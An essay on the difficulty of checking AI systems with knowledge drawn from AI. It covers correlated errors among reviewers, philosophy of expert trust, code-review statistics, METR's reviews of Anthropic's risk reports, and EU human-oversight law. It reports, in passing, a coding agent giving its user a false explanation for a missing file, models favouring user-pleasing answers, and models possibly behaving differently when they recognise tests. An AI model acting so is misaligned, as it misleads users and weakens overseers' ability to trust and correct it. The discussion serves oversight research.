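*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied open-ended work by having 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Making the same valid criticism is not an error, but reviewers who notice the same things are also likely to overlook the same things. A first AI reviewer therefore adds more new criticisms to a human panel than a second one does.

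### Learning about AI from AI

A new AI model is likely to give poor answers about what it can do and where it fails, because its training text contains very little about the model and much more about its predecessors. That text ends some months before the model's release, and most of what people write about the model appears afterwards. This is a problem for people who check AI systems, because they need this information and asking the model is the easiest way to get it.

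Suppose a model's training text ends in January, the company releases the model in September, and people use it for a year. Their questions come eight to twenty months after the text ends. Developers can reduce the problem by adding the model's name and version to every conversation, training it on facts about the product, or letting it search the web. But message limits, prices and whether a chatbot keeps notes on earlier chats depend on the software around the model, and the company can change that software at any time without retraining the model. Unless the software supplies the current facts, the model's most likely answer may describe an older version or a competitor's product.

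There is little direct evidence on how accurately current chatbots describe their own versions, features and limits, so any error rate would be unreliable. The closest results are about what a system has done or can do. Leith's coding agent gave its user a false explanation for a missing file, and Kaddour and colleagues' agents were overconfident when reviewing work by the same model, so either system would have reassured a user who asked for reassurance.

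AI models may be especially likely to give wrong answers about tools for building software with AI, since these tools change quickly and models already confuse versions of ordinary libraries. A checker can test such answers by reading the developer's documentation or trying the feature. Neither method will reveal a tendency that an AI system shows only in rare situations, which is often what a safety evaluator needs to know about.

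### Relying on what others know

One of the best replies to the worry is that people have always got most of their knowledge from others. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if Ann has good reasons to believe that Ben has good reasons to believe something, then Ann has good reasons to believe it too, even if she does not know Ben's evidence and could not understand it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. A layperson who insisted on working everything out would often end up with less reasonable beliefs than one who deferred to an expert.

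Hardwig's chain depends on Ben having good reasons. A language model may state a fact that appears thousands of times in its training text and then a guess, in the same tone. Relying on a model can still be reasonable. People rely on thermometers, which have no reasons at all, because thermometers have a good record. But a checker who uses a model's account of a subject to judge the same model's work is doing something like testing a thermometer by reading it twice.

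The problem of shared sources also predates AI. An engineer may check a bridge design with the same handbook the designer used, and if the handbook has a wrong figure, both will miss the fault. However, handbook publishers issue corrections, while mistakes in private chats with AI often go uncorrected.

### Choosing whom to believe

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five can still help with AI, though some have become much weaker.

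Novices usually cannot judge an expert's technical premises. Goldman suggested that they can sometimes judge how two experts argue, for example by noticing that only one of them answers every objection. Quick, smooth replies might indicate expertise, though Goldman recognized that they might only indicate skill at debating. Such replies are even weaker evidence of expertise when a model can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds.

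Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that even professional reviewers of academic papers long relied on such signs, treating clear prose as evidence of clear thinking and thorough description as evidence of a thorough method. This did little harm while good writing was hard to produce. Kostakos proposes that reviewers should now mostly ignore the writing. An argument is still useful when it leads to something the reader can test, such as a line of code or a prediction.

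Agreement among sources is where a common origin does the most damage, and Goldman worked out why. When a second source agrees with a first, the odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

Suppose the first source is right 80% of the time, and the second agrees with it in 95% of those cases. If the second also agrees in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong, its agreement raises the chance that the claim is true from 80% to 93%. If it agrees in 90% of those cases, the chance rises only to 81%. In Goldman's extreme case, followers believe whatever their guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. A chatbot, a blog post written with the same chatbot and a colleague who read the post may likewise amount to one source.

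Interests are still worth examining. An AI company benefits when people think its models are safe, so its claims deserve the same caution as any other seller's. A model has no financial interest of its own, but training on human approval can favor answers that please the user, which is a reason to discount its agreement with the user. Goldman also warned that a bias shared by a whole field is hard for an outsider to detect, because the experts don't visibly disagree. If most developers train models in similar ways, comparing their models will not reveal a bias the models share.

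A track record survives fluent writing better than any of the other signs. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. A user can keep a similar record for an AI by checking a sample of its answers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/*q* checks without finding an error before dropping review, where *q* is the highest error rate the user would accept. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row would be

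(1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*qn*)

which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. For an error rate of 1%, that means 300 clean checks on the same kind of task. A new version of the model may behave differently, so strictly speaking the count should start again. The method also needs a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right. Without one, the checker would be counting answers that looked right.

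That leaves assessments by people who know enough to judge experts. For AI systems, these include independent evaluators such as METR, but a novice then has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence about AI systems escaping human control as possible. Outside scientists could then see which evaluators had done good work, and companies would find it harder to hire overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that company secrets and limited staff will prevent complete openness.

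### What machine checks cover

People can check programs and formal proofs without relying on shared beliefs. A test compares a program's output with a specified result. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so it rejects a wrong step even if every mathematician and every model rates it correct. People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

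Someone still has to decide what the machine should check. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a sorting function works, and states the goal as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A function that always returns an empty list meets this goal, so the machine can correctly accept a proof about a useless program. The goal leaves out that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and a person who had learned this incomplete definition of sorting from the same AI would not notice the omission. Still, a statement of a few lines is far easier to read than a long proof, so machine checks greatly reduce how much people have to judge.

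Another good reply is that if AI becomes accurate enough, fewer errors may get through even if people become worse at checking. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong 5% of the time, and a checker who shared none of its errors let through errors in 1.5% of outputs. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, even a checker who shares half its errors lets through only 1.3%. The AI's error rate has to fall below about 2.3% for the second checker to let through fewer errors than the first did.

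The formula assumes that *r* and *m* stay the same, but both could rise. Accurate models share more of their errors, and checkers who expect good work check less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* tested what happens when that expectation is wrong. Reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts reached the client with a wrong figure.

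By the prompt's figures, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they opened a line that exposed it, and they had opened no such line in any of the 16 reviews where they let one through. This was a set task with invented time figures, so the rates may not hold in an office. But the failures came from reviewers not looking, which a company can reduce by requiring some lookups whatever the AI's reputation.

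AI can also make reviewers better. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists judged that 81.8% of the criticisms made only by AI reviewers were correct and 93.5% were well supported by evidence. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, though they matched only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. A human reviewer who reads an AI's comments after writing an independent review gets many valid points that other people would have missed. Reading the comments first might save time, but it could also draw the reviewer's attention to the same places the AI looked.

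### Judging safety research

These replies are weakest where nobody can run a test. Safety researchers try to forecast the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. They also try to work out whether a model is deceiving people, which requires deciding what it believes and intends. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives both as examples of work that is hard to verify, and tests whether models can at least judge which safety research proposals are worth pursuing.

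Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident about which was better. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the choice in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

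With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. In a November 2026 rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The 77% is a weak standard too. It measures agreement among researchers, who read many of the same papers and may share assumptions. It may take years to learn whether the proposals they preferred were better, and the rejected ones may never be tried. An AI that disagrees with the researchers could be right but would score as wrong on the test.

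Other results are more favorable to AI judges. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas from 12 fields without seeing which systems had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The model matched the experts less well on soundness, which was also where the experts agreed least with one another. People deciding whether to rely on a safety argument need to know above all whether it is sound, so the model's agreement with experts on novelty or importance is less reassuring than the averages suggest.

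AI systems have already overtaken experts at designing some experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

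The tasks explain much of the difference from TASTE. Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and gave each attempt a numerical score, so the model could check whether an idea had worked and try another. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) separates such "number-go-up" tasks from the rest of safety research. People can safely hand a task like improving resistance to known attacks to an AI they don't fully trust, because anyone can measure the result. They still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and whether a safety technique will keep working on a smarter model. Handing over the measurable tasks would give them more time for those questions, but they would need to keep enough skill and independent knowledge to answer them.

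### Code review at one company

Most checking of AI happens in ordinary workplaces, where the shortage of reviewers is already visible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that at the company that told its developers to double their output, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026. By then, the company labeled around 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

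| Pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Any AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. The number approved this way doubled, while the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month.

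The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. AI review may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. However, reversals mostly reflect faults that somebody notices soon, and the study could not measure hidden defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. An error shared by the AI author and the AI reviewer would tend to look right to both, so developers would be unlikely to reverse it quickly. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets. It recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

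### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A few organizations check the developers of AI systems. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. One review, published in May (METR, 2026), covered a section on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. One weakness was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own conclusion from other evidence, including its tests of the model.

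Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model might behave differently when it recognizes one. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but Claude belongs to the same family of models as the systems being assessed, so its review offers weak protection against errors they share.

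METR's review of these claims appeared on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on the success of the safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as models become more capable.

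Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could not have reached this view, which supports Cotra's case for publishing evidence.

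Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, along with the report, for a second review, which covered the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators can thus disagree with a developer on an important point even when they depend on it for access. METR could not have reached this disagreement by checking only whether the report was internally consistent.

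### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
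- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

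These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU changed the timetable in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring and credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would postpone. Even after these dates, Article 14 will not cover most programmers who use a coding assistant, because ordinary software development is not on the high-risk list.

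Article 14 covers much of what a good checker needs, but it does not specify where overseers should get their knowledge. An employer could train them with a chatbot built on the same model as the system they oversee. The overseers might then know how to stop the system and understand the danger of relying on it too much, yet still accept an error because they had learned it from the chatbot. The rule for remote identification requires two people to check each match separately, but two people who took the same training can still make the same mistake.
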